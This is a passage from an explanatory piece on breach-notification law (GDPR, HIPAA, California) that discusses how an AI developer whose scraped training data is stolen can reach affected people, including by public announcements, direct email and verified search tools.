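Under the Council's proposal, the Irish deadline would move to Friday 6 November. If more than 500 of the patients live in one state, the hospital must also inform the news media there. The hospital's 60 days could start earlier than the table shows, because under HIPAA they run from the day reasonable diligence would have revealed the breach.

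People affected by the same theft therefore have different rights. A woman in Cork whose recording mentions her depression should be told about the breach within days. A man in California whose recording contains only his voice and an argument with his brother may have no right to be told, because a plain recording is not necessarily biometric data under state law. The company would do better to tell everybody on 9 November, because waiting until December gives the thief more time and the Californians will probably read about the breach anyway once the European messages go out.

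### People whose contact details nobody has

Unlike the company in this example, which knows its users, a developer that loses scraped web data may hold information on millions of people who have never heard of the developer. It probably didn't notify many of them individually when it collected their data either, since the GDPR also has an exception for disproportionate effort at that stage. The UK's Information Commissioner has called web scraping for AI training "invisible processing" for this reason.

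After a breach, Article 34 of the GDPR allows a public announcement in place of individual messages, but the announcement must inform people "in an equally effective manner". A notice on the developer's website is unlikely to do that, because people would need to know that the developer exists and suspect that it has their data. Under Article 11, a controller also need not collect more information about people just to identify them for GDPR compliance, which makes them harder to reach.

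American law has similar substitutes for individual notice. In California, a business without enough contact details can post a notice on its website for 30 days and inform statewide media. Under HIPAA, a hospital with ten or more patients it can't reach must post a notice for 90 days or use major media, and provide a free telephone number. These rules work tolerably well for former patients, who at least remember the hospital.

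A developer may still need to warn people when the stolen data were already public. Some of the original pages will have disappeared, so the stolen copy may be the only one left, and people are easier to identify from a combined dataset than from scattered pages.

The claim that a developer has no contact details for the people affected is also often untrue. For example, Hong and colleagues found résumés in CommonPool, and résumés usually include email addresses. The developer should search the most sensitive records for addresses, write to those people individually, and use the public announcement to reach everyone else. It can also ask the websites it scraped to pass on a warning to their users.

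The announcement should name those websites and the dates of collection, so that somebody who posted on a forum in 2019 can tell that she may be affected. An online search tool would help too, but it must first check that the searcher controls the email address or account. Otherwise anyone could use it to find out whether a particular person is in the dataset, which is what a membership inference attack tries to learn from a model.

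These measures don't reach a person who appears only in other people's words, such as the brother in the recording. He has no account through which a website could contact him, and his name may be too common to identify him. He is unlikely to find out unless his sister tells him.
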